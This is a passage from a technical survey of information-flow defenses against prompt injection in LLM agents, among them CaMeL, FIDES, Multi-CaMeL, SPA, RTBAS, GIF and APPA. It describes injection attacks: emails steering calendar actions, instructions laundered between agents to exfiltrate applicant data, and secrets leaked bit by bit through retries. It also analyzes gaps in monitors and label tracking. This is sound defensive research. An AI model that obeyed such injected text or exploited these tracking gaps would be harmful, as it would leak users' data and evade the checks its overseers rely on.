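In GAAP, the model writes a plan as a list of numbered instructions. Each instruction either calls a tool or compares two values and jumps to one of two other instructions. A jump back to an earlier instruction makes a loop. GAAP builds a graph of these jumps and, for each comparison, finds the first instruction that every route from it must pass through, which compiler designers call the nearest post-dominator. When the plan reaches the comparison, GAAP taints every instruction on every route to that point, including the route not taken,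 with the private data used in the comparison. If the comparison is part of a loop, GAAP taints the whole loop.

In the program with x, y and z, this treatment would make y secret in both runs, so the test on y would make z secret too.

For example, a plan might compare the user's date of birth with a cutoff and send an airline one of two fixed words. Neither word contains the date, but GAAP taints both words with the date. Before either message goes out, GAAP checks whether the user has allowed the airline to have the date of birth, and prompts the user if no decision is recorded. The same check applies if only one branch sends a message, so the absence of a message can't reveal the date to an airline the user has refused.

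If a refusal stopped the plan, the stop could reveal information to an attacker. When GAAP refuses, it returns an error value with the same taint and continues the plan. Stanley and colleagues say this keeps an attacker from observing the refusal.

Tainting both branches can restrict data unnecessarily, for instance when both give the same result. Older analysis tools that tracked implicit flows produced many false alarms for similar reasons. This tracking is easier in GAAP because its plans use a very simple language. Stanley and colleagues designed that language because they considered existing taint trackers for Python incomplete or unsound. In their tests, GAAP blocked every data disclosure attack and lowered task success by at most 10%.

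These guarantees cover only confidentiality. GAAP does not label data as trusted or untrusted, and it does not stop an injection that changes the agent's path without disclosing anything private. A stranger's email could determine whether the agent creates a calendar event or deletes one. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with a system that enforces control-flow integrity. That would keep the email from adding a deletion to the plan, but if the plan already had a branch that deletes events, the email could still select it.

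## Retries, new plans and messages between agents

A planner that writes its program before seeing any data must make assumptions about that data, so some of its programs fail. If it writes another program after a failure, the new program can depend on that failure, which untrusted or secret data may have caused. Information from a run can also reach a planner through tool results, messages from other agents and results saved for later requests.

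### Failed runs in CaMeL

Suppose an email in the meeting example gives the date in a format the calendar does not accept. The calendar call fails, and CaMeL requests a new program from the planner. An ordinary error message might quote the rejected date, and an attacker could have written an instruction in place of the date. To limit this risk, CaMeL censors error messages before they reach the planner.

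Censoring removes the text, but the planner still receives notice that its program failed. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's retry loop is ordinary Python code outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Each new attempt therefore starts untainted, even though the planner wrote it in response to the last failure.

The main risk to secrets comes from repeated attempts. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each pass-or-fail result can leak at most one bit. Most information-flow guarantees tolerate a leak of that size, but the leaks accumulate, as they do with short answers to the planner. After k attempts, up to k bits can be revealed, so twenty attempts could distinguish about a million possible secrets. If each attempt can depend on earlier results, it can narrow down the remaining possibilities. Garby and colleagues conclude that anything able to rerun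 such a program freely could extract a whole secret, one bit at a time.

How much a retry loop can reveal depends on when it stops. A loop that ends at the first success and allows at most k attempts has k + 1 possible outcomes, because it can succeed on any one of the k attempts or fail on all of them. It can therefore reveal at most log₂(k + 1) bits per request, or about 3.5 bits for ten attempts. The total grows if the agent handles many requests, or if the planner also learns what kind of error occurred. CaMeL's censoring reduces the risk of revealing information through the kind of error, but Garby and colleagues note that it has no formal guarantee.

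For integrity, a retry is much like a branch in the plan. The untrusted data determines whether the agent finishes the original program or runs a replacement. But nobody can inspect the replacement in advance, because the planner hasn't written it yet. If the planner learns only that the program failed, an attacker can trigger a new plan but has little control over its contents.

### Practicing on simulated data

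Garby and colleagues could not use an untracked loop in Randori, their banking agent, because their language tracks labels through the whole agent. If real data caused one attempt to fail, the taint would carry over to the next attempt and then to the final plan. Tools that require trusted data, such as the one that sends money, would then not run.

In Randori, the planner therefore writes a program that the agent first runs on an artificial bank account and artificial files. Since no outsider has written any of this data, the agent can trust every tool result and the planner can use the errors to repair the program. Once the program works, the agent runs it on the real account. The planner finishes before any real data appears, so failures during practice reveal nothing about that data.

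Practice runs also avoid repeated actions, a problem unrelated to information flow. If a program fails halfway through a real run, it may already have made a payment, and a second attempt could repeat that payment.

The practice data has to resemble the real data closely enough to expose mistakes in the program. It can't expose policy violations, because all of it is trusted, so a program can succeed on it and then break a policy on the real account. Garby and colleagues' language also has no built-in error handling, so a program can't recover from many errors in the real run. They count both limitations among Randori's disadvantages, although it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies.

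### f-secure and its proof

A planner can also write its plan one step at a time and read only the trusted results. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) proposed such a system, f-secure, before CaMeL and FIDES appeared. Its planner writes a step that names a tool or model and its inputs. An executor carries out the step, and a security monitor determines which parts of the result the planner may read. The planner can refer to the other parts only by the number of the step that produced them.

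In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to read emails about company budgets and notify a manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search returns two emails from coworkers, whom the user trusts, and one from an attacker. The monitor shows the planner only the coworkers' emails. One of them gives a budget of $1,024, so the planner sends the notification.

Wu and colleagues call their security property execution trace non-compromise. Let π be a sequence of steps and q the user's request, and let Q₁ and Q₂ be two collections of information that differ only in their untrusted items. The property requires

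Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂].

Untrusted data must not change the probability of any sequence of steps. This is integrity noninterference for the planner's steps, but not for everything the tools do. The same step can pass different untrusted text to a tool in different runs, because the step refers to that text by number. As *SPA* notes, f-secure does not check the integrity of the arguments in every tool call.

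For planning, the proof shows that the monitor gives the planner only trusted information. For execution, it shows that a tool can't edit the list of steps, and that anything computed from untrusted data stays untrusted. But the proof doesn't cover what happens when a step fails and the monitor gets a different step from the planner. If the failed step was reading an untrusted file, the file's contents may have caused the failure. Two runs that differ only in that file could then follow different steps, even though the theorem rules this out.

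The threat model excludes attacks on tool availability, and this exclusion might cover a file that makes a tool fail. But the theorem has no such exception, so it needs either an extra assumption or a different treatment of failures.

The implementation has a similar gap. Its tool for joining two files returns only a success or failure message, which Wu and colleagues label trusted because it contains no text from the files. But whether the tool succeeds may depend on an untrusted file, in which case their own rule for combining labels should make the message untrusted too.

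Costa and colleagues write that f-secure in practice "allows insecure implicit flows to taint plans", but they give no details. Both the failure signals and the trusted confirmations fit that description. Each shows the planner only whether a step worked, which gives an attacker far less control than an instruction in the planner's input would.

FIDES can leak information in a similar way. Costa and colleagues' formal algorithm ends the run when a policy refuses a call, but the version they tested reports the refusal to the planner and continues. If the call's recipient comes from a hidden variable, the refusal can reveal something about its value to the planner. This doesn't contradict their guarantee, which explicitly excludes implicit flows, whereas f-secure's theorem is supposed to cover them.

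Wu and colleagues' tests do not settle how serious the gap is. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 injection cases, no attack succeeded against f-secure with any of four models, while 17.4% to 51.6% of the benchmark's basic attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, depending on the model. But the researchers labeled every tool result untrusted, so f-secure's planner never saw an injection, and none of the attacks was designed to exploit failures. In the tests of ordinary tasks, they labeled every result trusted. Those tests show that the step format works well, but they don't measure how many tasks an agent fails when the monitor hides data from its planner.

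### Planners that read untrusted text

Some designs let the planner read everything, so the agent can respond to whatever it finds, including details that no short typed answer could convey. An injection may then change what the planner tries to do, and these designs rely on checks of its code or tool calls to limit the harm.

In TACIT, the agent writes some Scala code, reads the result and writes more. The compiler tracks capabilities, which are values that a program must hold before it can use a resource such as a file or a network connection. According to Garby and colleagues, this prevents the agent's code from sending classified data over a connection that isn't authorized to carry it. TACIT gives up control-flow integrity, because a web page can lead the agent to write a program that nobody planned. It still guarantees that code that compiles follows the rules on access and classified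 data.

*Language-Based Agent Control* makes the same exchange in Haskell. A developer writes the surrounding application and expresses its policies through types and labels. The type checker applies the same rules to the agent's code as to the developer's. An untrusted document can influence the next program the agent writes, but that program must still satisfy the policies. As with CaMeL, enforcing the policies substantially reduces the number of tasks the agent completes.

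A plan fixed in advance stops many attacks without any policy, because those attacks need actions that the plan does not contain. Garby and colleagues point out that TACIT and *Language-Based Agent Control* have no such plan, so their checks have to stop every attack that persuades the model. Neither has a machine-checked proof that covers the whole agent, although both rely on mature compilers, which have been tested much more than an interpreter written for one project.

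*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies the idea to agents that run for long periods, write their own tools and start other agents. The system separates what an agent can ask for from what it may do, so an agent that writes a new tool gains another way to make requests but no new access to existing files or accounts. Zhang explicitly does not claim to stop untrusted text from changing a model's plan.

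Agent libOS applies two checks at the point where an action would take effect:

- The operation check requires the agent to hold a capability for the resource and to stay within the limits of its current task and budget. A fixed policy or a person must also allow the action.
- The flow check applies when an operation sends data out. It compares the data's labels with what the recipient may receive, and requires the data to be trustworthy enough for the operation. Permission to release a secret does not make untrusted data trusted.

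In Zhang's definitions, only the flow check has an integrity requirement. An injected email could therefore make an agent delete a calendar event that it has permission to delete, unless a policy or a person blocked the deletion. Control-flow integrity would prevent this if the plan for the meeting request contained no deletion. Agent libOS would prevent it only if the task's permissions excluded deletions.

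In the main set of tests, Agent libOS completed all 33 tasks. Zhang reports 0 out of 119 for both unauthorized effects and wrongly refused actions. Zhang also ran 42 trials with a real model, but says the results only describe that setup and don't estimate how often agents would behave safely elsewhere.

A planner that reads untrusted text can still satisfy a strict integrity policy if the system marks everything the planner does afterward as untrusted. The basic planner in the FIDES tests worked this way, which is why it completed so many fewer tasks with the policy checks on. Letting the planner read more helps only with actions that the policies still permit after it has read untrusted data.

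### Messages between agents

Developers often divide a large task among several agents, with a parent agent calling child agents as if they were tools. Each child treats its parent as its user. If the parent's message contains text from an untrusted source, the child's planner will read that text as a trusted instruction.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A database agent ran queries, a notification agent could send emails and Slack messages, and a parent agent coordinated them. The user asked them to send Julie a summary of job applicants' information on Slack. The researchers had injected an instruction into the database. It reached neither the database agent's planner nor the parent's, so both kept to their original plans. But the parent's program put the summary, which contained the injected instruction, into the message that told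 the notification agent what to do. That agent's planner received the instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' information to an outsider.

Each agent kept to a plan based on input it treated as trusted, but the database had influenced the whole system's plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted as it passes between agents.

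They also prove that the problem is general. Consider any system with at least two agents, arranged as a tree, in which some tool returns untrusted data. Assume that users can ask an agent to call any of its tools and return the result, or to use one tool's result in a call to another. There is then always a request that breaks control-flow integrity for the whole system:

- If the agent with the untrusted tool has a child, a user can ask it to put the tool's result into its instructions to the child.
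- If it has only a parent, a user can have the parent call it once to get the result and then call it again with instructions based on that result.

The proof shows that such a request exists, but it doesn't show that ordinary requests often have this form. Protecting each agent can still stop attacks that depend on changing the plan of the agent that first reads the data. In a separate test, an injection in public data failed in all five trials to make a database agent read a private database.

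Multi-CaMeL addresses this by dividing each call between agents into two parts. One is a message in ordinary language, which the child's planner reads. The other is a set of variables carrying data that only the child's running program can use. The interpreter requires that the message not depend on any tool result. The variables keep their labels, so a policy on one of the child's tools can still check where a value originally came from. In the job applicant example, the parent would use the message to tell the notification agent to send the supplied text to Julie, and would pass the summary as a variable.

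With this separation, a child's plan depends only on trusted messages. An analyst could replace each call to a child with the plan the child would write and get one large plan for the whole system. Untrusted data can't add a path to that plan, but it can still affect which existing path the system takes. For instance, a tool result may determine which of two prepared messages a parent sends.

Multi-CaMeL uses CaMeL's interpreter, which can miss the influence of a branch that a program does not take. A message could therefore depend on untrusted data undetected. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their security argument assumes correct tracking, which the current software may not always provide. Multi-CaMeL does not retry failed programs, so it avoids the leak through CaMeL's retry loop.

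To measure the effect, they divided AgentDojo's tools among groups of two to four agents and added a parent agent to coordinate each group. They set no policies on tool calls, so the test covers only control-flow integrity. For each model and setup, the table gives the share of 949 attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
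| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The difference between 0.2% and 0.0% is about nine attacks in 4,745 runs. Each of these attacks crossed a boundary between agents in the way the theory predicts. The low rate is a poor estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed, because the benchmark's attacks were not written to exploit these boundaries. The job-applicant example is better evidence that the weakness matters.

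Multi-CaMeL lowers task completion only slightly more than protecting each agent separately. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

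Some failures happened because a parent agent had written its program before its child replied, so it couldn't react to what the child returned. When a child had no data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes supplied data for a different machine or period, and the parent carried on as if the data were correct.

Agent libOS also keeps labels on messages between agents, and the receiving agent must have permission to receive data with those labels. A secret therefore doesn't become public by passing through a child agent. But the child's model may still read an injected instruction in the message, since the system doesn't hide untrusted text from planners.

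### Results kept for later requests

An agent that remembers earlier work can pass untrusted data to its later plans. In an example from *SPA*, on Monday a user asks an agent to retrieve an invoice and keep its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and an injected instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the planner reads the stored invoice, the instruction may change the plan. Even if the planner never reads the invoice, the agent may pay the attacker's account.

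SPA stores each result's value with a label and a description. The description gives the result's format, what it represents and which request produced it. The planner writes what the result represents before any tool runs, so an attacker who controls the result, such as a malicious invoice, can't write that part. When a later request arrives, the planner sees only the description and uses it to decide whether the result is relevant. If it is, the plan includes a step to retrieve the value, which keeps its original label.

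SPA also has no retry loop. It calls the planner once per request, and if the plan is invalid or a tool fails, the request ends. Before running any tool, SPA checks the labels throughout the finished plan, including both sides of each branch. A refusal at this stage depends on the plan and the labels, so it reveals nothing about what the tools would have returned.

A little information may still pass from one request to the next. SPA saves results only after a request succeeds, so a missing result could reveal to the next planner that the earlier request failed. The user may also notice the failure and ask again in different words. In both cases, the next plan could depend on whether untrusted data caused an error, though the planner still wouldn't receive that data.

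On AgentDojo-MQ, which turns AgentDojo's tasks into series of related requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded against SPA with label checks on. When a later request needed an available earlier result, the agent with these checks retrieved it in 89.9% of cases, even though stored values were hidden from the planner. Without the checks, it did so in 95.4% of cases.

The label checks lowered task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because they reject plans that pass untrusted results to actions requiring trusted data. If the payment tool requires trusted data, SPA blocks Tuesday's payment even when the invoice is genuine.

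## Deciding which data counts as untrusted

Integrity noninterference compares two runs that differ only in their untrusted data, so a designer must first decide which data is untrusted. A field labeled as trusted has the same value in both runs, so the agent can pass the comparison however strongly that field affects its actions. If the designer labeled everything as trusted, the agent would satisfy noninterference and have no protection. Labeling data as trusted too readily can therefore let in as much influence as a loose policy, and nobody would notice the problem from reading the policy.

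Data can be labeled as more trusted than it should be if a designer trusts data that strangers can affect, or if a system labels a model's answer as more trusted than the text in its prompt.

### Labels at the source

Costa and colleagues trusted every AgentDojo field that none of the benchmark's attacks targeted, including the amounts and dates of bank transactions. They had considered instead trusting fields that outsiders can't easily forge, such as sender addresses authenticated by mail servers and system-generated timestamps.

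This is why the FIDES planner could change a user's password because of one large payment. It had read only trusted fields, so the conversation stayed trusted. Costa and colleagues say the run broke no policy, which is correct given their labels. But if the payment came from someone else, that person chose the amount that led the planner to act. A stranger could therefore influence a protected action without any data being labeled untrusted.

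Zhong, Chen and colleagues (*RTBAS*, 2025) labeled AgentDojo without reference to its attacks. They marked text that tools fetch from external sources as untrusted and text the user wrote as trusted. In one of the 629 attack tests, the user's own text contained a possible injection, which their system did not track. Costa and colleagues' rule excluded this kind of error in advance. Zhong, Chen and colleagues conclude that the guarantees are only as good as the labels and policies.

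Zhong and colleagues suggest that an email's sender field might be trusted because it has a strict format. Authentication is a better reason to trust it, since a false address can also have the right format.

Unlabeled data needs a default label. Zhong and colleagues treat it as public and trusted. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) recommends the most restrictive label instead. Somebody then notices a forgotten label because it blocks a task, whereas under the lenient default the same mistake removes a protection while everything appears to work.

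A correct label can also disappear later. Zhong and colleagues describe a messaging tool that may handle private data and a second tool that returns sent messages as public. If the agent sends the user a private note and then reads it back, the note comes back labeled public. The skipped branches and untracked retries in CaMeL cause similar losses. Garby and colleagues conclude more generally that a guarantee covers only what the system tracks.

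### Upgrading a document with a classifier

Costa and colleagues mention that a system could deliberately upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted if an off-the-shelf classifier finds no prompt injections in it. They warn that relying on probabilistic detectors and model decisions could weaken the security guarantees too much.

A classifier that only blocks suspicious documents adds protection, because whatever it misses is still untrusted. But if the system trusts any document the classifier passes, a missed injection gains the same standing as the user's own request, and the policy engine can no longer stop it. Garby and colleagues call inspecting prompts for malicious content an arms race in which each new detector leads to a new way around it.

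An upgrade also covers more than the classifier checked. A forged bill may contain a false account number but no instruction to the model. Even a perfect injection detector would pass the bill, and the account number would then count as trusted.

### Keeping only the labels that mattered

Even if every source is labeled correctly, a system needs a rule for labeling what a model writes. *SPA* keeps the strict rule, under which an answer inherits every label in its input, and adds the label of the conditions under which the step runs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes label propagation through language models as an open problem and the strict rule as the only safe assumption at present. This assumption is often too pessimistic. Suppose an agent has summarized some newsletters, and the user then asks it to create a calendar event at a specific time. The newsletters have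 nothing to do with the event, but they are still in the conversation, so the calendar call becomes untrusted.

Siddiqui and colleagues try to find a smaller set of documents that would have supported the same answer. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers the prompt using all the documents.
2. The system tries more permissive labels. For each one, it keeps only the documents that the label allows and measures how likely the model would have been to write the same answer from those.
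3. If the answer remains likely enough, the model writes a new answer from the reduced set.
4. The system returns the new answer with the more permissive label.

They measure likelihood by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. If the model gives the answer's n tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A reduced set passes if it raises the perplexity by no more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.2, for example, a set that raises the perplexity from 2.0 to 2.1 would pass, and one that raises it to 3.0 would fail.

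Rewriting the answer is essential for security because the first answer might contain something from an untrusted document, even if the model would have been nearly as likely to give that answer from the trusted documents alone. The model writes the second answer without seeing the excluded documents, so their text can't affect its wording.

Siddiqui and colleagues prove that the search finds all the most permissive acceptable labels if adding documents never makes the answer less useful. Real models don't always behave this way, so the search can miss a better label, which makes the system less convenient but no less secure. On three datasets, it found exactly the right label in at least 75% of cases and improved on the strict label in at least half. In conversations with agents, it produced a more permissive label more than 85% of the time than a baseline in which the model predicts the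 label itself. The search can be slow. Zhong and colleagues estimate that it needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical set of four to six security levels.

The remaining guarantee is slightly weaker than noninterference. Whether a reduced set passes depends on the first answer, which the untrusted documents helped shape. With two labels, those documents can therefore influence only whether the system returns a trusted answer that ignores them or an untrusted answer that uses them. This implicit flow carries at most one bit per answer.

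### Hiding irrelevant text in RTBAS

RTBAS applies a similar idea to every step of a tool-calling agent. It divides the conversation into regions, each with its own label. Before the planner writes its next message, a screener predicts which regions the message needs. RTBAS joins the labels of those regions and hides from the planner every region whose label is more restrictive than the joined label. If a tool call in the planner's message breaks a policy, RTBAS prompts the user.

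In the newsletter example, the screener should mark the newsletters as irrelevant. RTBAS would then hide them, and the calendar call would remain trusted. In the original meeting request, the screener should mark the emails as relevant, so the call would be untrusted and the user would have to approve it.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners:

- A judging model reads the whole conversation, with each region marked, and lists the regions that matter.
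- An attention-based screener has the planner draft a message first. A small open model then estimates how much harder the draft would be to predict without each input token. From these scores, a small neural network classifies each region as relevant or irrelevant.

The network learned from 40 labeled AgentDojo cases and reached 81% accuracy on test data. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, both screeners stopped every attack that broke the policy. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the judging model and 7.4% with the attention screener, although in these tests RTBAS skipped forbidden calls instead of asking the user, as it normally would. The losses were concentrated in the Slack tasks, where the agent completed 22% with the judging model and 33% with the attention screener. Many of those tasks require the agent to read an untrusted website and act on it, so no accurate screener could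 have cleared them. In the banking tasks, both screeners roughly doubled the number of tokens used.

A separate test covered accidental leaks of private data in 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks. The table shows in how many cases each method asked the user unnecessarily or failed to ask when it should have. The last column shows how often each method correctly identified all the categories of private data behind a tool call.

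| Method | Asked unnecessarily | Failed to ask | Exact categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide all private data | 0 | 19 | 22.3% |
| Ask before every call | 11 | 0 | 56.7% |
| RTBAS, judging model | 3 | 4 | 70.0% |
| RTBAS, attention | 6 | 4 | 57.3% |

The judging model clearly did better than both simple methods. The attention-based screener produced fewer unnecessary questions than the second method, but it identified the exact categories barely more often than assuming that every call uses all the private data in the conversation.

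Zhong and colleagues argue that a screener's mistakes can't compromise security, because the planner never sees a region that the screener wrongly dismissed. This is true of the region's contents, but both screeners read a conversation that includes untrusted text, so that text can affect what they hide. If two runs differ only in one email, RTBAS could hide the email in one and allow a protected call, but show it in the other and block the same call. As with Siddiqui and colleagues' method, using two labels limits this influence to one bit per message, though the bits add up over a long conversation.

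Hiding text from a planner can also cause a bad decision. Without relevant information, the planner may guess, as the FIDES planner did when it judged a payment by its amount, and its guess would carry a trusted label.

### Measuring influence inside the model

*GIF* (Geometric Information Flow; Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how strongly each part of a prompt affects an output that the model has already begun to write.

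A language model converts text into lists of numbers called embeddings. GIF treats a passage as more influential the more the model's prediction for the next token would change if a little random noise were added to the passage's embeddings. Štorek and colleagues define the flow as the mutual information between the noise and the next token, which is how much seeing the token would reveal about the noise.

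Computing this quantity exactly is impractical for a large model, so they replace the model near the current prompt with a simpler channel. Let τ be the variance of the noise, and let s₁, s₂ and so on measure how strongly the prediction responds to noise in different directions. They prove that

flow ≤ ½ Σᵢ log(1 + τsᵢ) + o(τ),

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ as the noise approaches zero. In practice, the system estimates the sum of the sᵢ by sending random test signals forward and backward through the network.

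In their example, a hiring assistant reads a CV that contains an injected instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the injected text, compared with 27 bits to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 bits to the rest of the prompt. A separate component, which Štorek and colleagues call a declassifier, then decides whether to allow the flow. It can be a small language model that receives GIF's ranking of the input tokens.

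Štorek and colleagues tested the method on three agent benchmarks, including AgentDojo, with six open-weight models. GIF alone caught nearly all the harmful flows. Its ranking improved the judgments of a small model, Qwen 3 8B, by up to 17% on average, on a score that penalizes missed violations more than false alarms. Qwen 3 8B with GIF matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, at less than one eightieth of the inference cost. GIF scores computed on a small model also carried over to models up to 200 times larger, so the method could be usable with commercial models whose internals are closed.

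The proof is computer-checked, but it covers only very small changes to the embeddings. Noninterference concerns what would happen if the mailbox held different emails. An answer might hardly change when an email's embeddings shift slightly, but still go from "yes" to "no" when the sender writes something else. GIF's bits are therefore not comparable to the log₂ n limit on a choice among n options, which holds for anything an attacker writes. The proof also does not establish whether the declassifier will make the right decision.

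### When an estimate does the endorsing

The case for these methods is that if every call in a long conversation is labeled untrusted, a policy can't use the label to distinguish an attack from ordinary work. It must block both or ask the user about both, and Zhong and colleagues warn that users who face constant requests start approving them without thinking. Štorek and colleagues add that noninterference is too strong a target for language models, because any token may weakly affect any later one.

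The case against is that a statistical estimate now decides when untrusted data can become trusted, a decision somebody used to make. How serious this is depends on what the system does after the estimate. Siddiqui and colleagues' method and RTBAS hide the dismissed text before the model writes the final version, so a wrong estimate mostly makes the system less useful and leaves a narrow implicit flow. GIF measures the influence of untrusted text on an output that the model produced with that text in view. If GIF and its declassifier underestimate the influence, the system lets through an output that the injected text has already shaped. The objection therefore applies fully to GIF and to classifiers that upgrade documents, but only partly to the two methods that hide text.

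None of these methods can help when the task actually depends on untrusted data. In the meeting request, the email influences the calendar call, so an accurate estimate would leave the call as untrusted as before.

### Recovering from taint in APPA

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, keep the strict rule for labels and concentrate on what an agent can do when it blocks a call. They prove that reading more data never helps, because each new item can only leave the conversation's label unchanged or make it more restrictive. When a call fails a check, the monitor therefore searches for other routes that the deployer has registered:

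- The agent can complete a missing prerequisite, such as logging a clearance before it sends a contract.
- An outside authority can approve that exact call, without changing any label.
- A registered component can clean or relabel the data.
- The agent can do the risky reading in a separate branch.

A branch keeps the taint out of the main conversation, so the main agent has to create it before any emails are read. For the meeting request, the main agent would create a child agent with a copy of its conversation and specify the form of the answer, such as a Boolean and a date in a fixed format, with no free text allowed. The child would read the emails and return its answer, and ordinary software would check the answer's form and discard the child's conversation.

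Kravchenko and colleagues state that checking an answer's form doesn't make it true. A malicious email can still cause the child to return a false "yes", and the answer remains untrusted unless the deployer has decided to trust such answers. Trusting them is the same relaxation as accepting an untrusted Boolean in FIDES, but here the deployer has to register the decision.

APPA has a third option for unlabeled data. It marks the label as unknown and allows the data to be used until a call requires the label. A registered component called a cast must then supply it, up to a limit set in advance, or the call fails. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that casts can't undo restrictions the conversation already has. But the result is as safe as complete labeling only if each cast returns a label at least as restrictive as the correct one. If the cast is a classifier, its errors matter here too, although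 the limit restricts their effect.

On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated corporate assignments, APPA completed 176, 179 and 180 of 200 runs with each of three models, and no attack succeeded in any of the 600 runs. Many of the completed runs depended on the recovery routes. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88% of runs, compared with 56.5% without child branches and 35% without the monitor's suggested remedies. Attacks failed in all three versions.

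But Kravchenko and colleagues designed Bench-Corp around these mechanisms, so it probably favors APPA. On AgentThreatBench, an existing suite of 24 tasks, APPA again allowed no attacks but completed only 64.2% to 76.7% of runs, compared with 83.3% to 97.5% for the unprotected agent. Some of that gap comes from a scorer that checks for exact phrases, which APPA's typed answers often lacked even when correct.

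## Endorsement written into plans, and approval by the user

When a classifier or a loose policy lets untrusted data through, a reviewer may find it hard to tell which values the agent trusted. An explicit endorsement shows this by naming the value. A planner can write endorsements into its program before it sees any data, or the agent can stop and ask the user for approval.

### The endorse command

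The language of Garby and colleagues has an endorse command that takes a value and a target label. The interpreter also keeps a context label, written pc, which records what has influenced the choice of the instruction now running. If i is the target's integrity and s is the value's own confidentiality, the command returns the same value with the label

pc ⊔ (i, s).

The paragraph labeled (U, H) is untrusted and secret. Endorsing it in a trusted, public context gives (T, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (T, H). The paragraph is now trusted but still secret, because the formula does not use the target's confidentiality. In an untrusted context, the same command gives (U, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (U, H), so the label stays the same.

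Endorsements in injected code have no effect. When a model's answer contains code, the interpreter runs that code under the label of the conversation that produced it. If the conversation includes a stranger's email, all of the code runs in an untrusted context, where endorsement does nothing. Randori's planner writes its program before it reads any real data, so its endorsements do work.

This protection fails if the program has already endorsed the email. The conversation then counts as trusted, and so does any code the model writes from it, including further endorsements. Garby and colleagues sketch a wrapper, robust_endorse, that puts an extra mark on everything it endorses and stops the program if it tries to endorse marked data. The tools' trust checks have to be rewritten to accept the mark. The wrapper would block none of the endorsements in Randori's plans, because none of them endorses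 a value derived from an earlier endorsement. Its general guarantees are still unproved.

CaMeL's interpreter shows why it helps to declare endorsements. Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into a string in this interpreter makes the value trusted. This in effect endorses the value, but nothing in the plan marks it as an endorsement.

### What the insulated theorem promises

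The theorem that no endorsement can leak secrets is called insulated because its observer ignores integrity labels and looks only at confidentiality. For this observer, the language's noninterference guarantee for secrets holds whatever an attacker writes and whatever the program endorses, even in code that a model generates during the run.

The theorem does not guarantee integrity. An endorsed account number can determine who receives a payment, and the theorem still holds as long as the payment reveals no secret. The proof also works with confidentiality and integrity swapped, for a command that declassifies secrets and leaves integrity unchanged. If one command could change both the confidentiality and integrity parts of a label, the theorem would still be true but guarantee nothing.

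The guarantee is much stronger for plans that contain no endorsement. Even a fully compromised planner can't bypass the label checks in the tools, provided the developer has labeled the sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. Once a plan endorses a value, those checks treat the value as trusted. The proof also assumes that all data sources are part of the program, which is a simplification for an agent that uses outside services.

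### Randori with and without endorsement

Randori has eleven banking tools and enforces a subset of CaMeL's policies. Sending money requires a trusted recipient, and changing the password requires a trusted new password. Scheduling a payment requires only a trusted amount, so an account number from an untrusted file can reach the scheduling tool without endorsement.

The table shows how many runs Garby and colleagues found successful on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The ordinary runs cover 16 tasks and the runs under attack cover 144 task-injection pairs, with three runs of each task or pair.

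| Model | Ordinary runs, with endorsement | Ordinary runs, without | Runs under attack, with endorsement | Runs under attack, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | Not tested | 281 of 432 | Not tested |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 30 of 48 | 274 of 432 | 260 of 432 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 26 of 48 | 257 of 432 | 243 of 432 |

Three of the 16 tasks ask the agent to read a file and then take an action that requires trusted data, which it can't do without endorsement. At most nine of the 48 ordinary runs therefore depend on endorsement, and Randori often fails two of those three tasks anyway. The confidence intervals for ordinary runs extend about 20 percentage points or more on either side, so the drops of 10 to 12.5 points would be weak evidence if their cause weren't already known.

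Endorsement also explains only part of Randori's lead over CaMeL. With MiMo-v2.5, CaMeL completed 18 ordinary runs when its policies were on, while Randori completed 26 without endorsement and 31 with it. Eight of Randori's 13 extra runs therefore have some other cause, and looser policies are a likely one.

Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs. Both used the forged payment request, which worked in two of its three attempts with GPT-5.2. The overall success rate is low mainly because few pairings give an attacker this opportunity.

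The tests show less about how much endorsement weakens security than they seem to, because the researchers didn't run the version without endorsement on GPT-5.2, the only model with which an attack succeeded. With the other two models, Randori resisted every attack with or without endorsement. The reason to think that removing endorsement would have stopped the two successful attacks is that the policy makes send_money reject an untrusted recipient.

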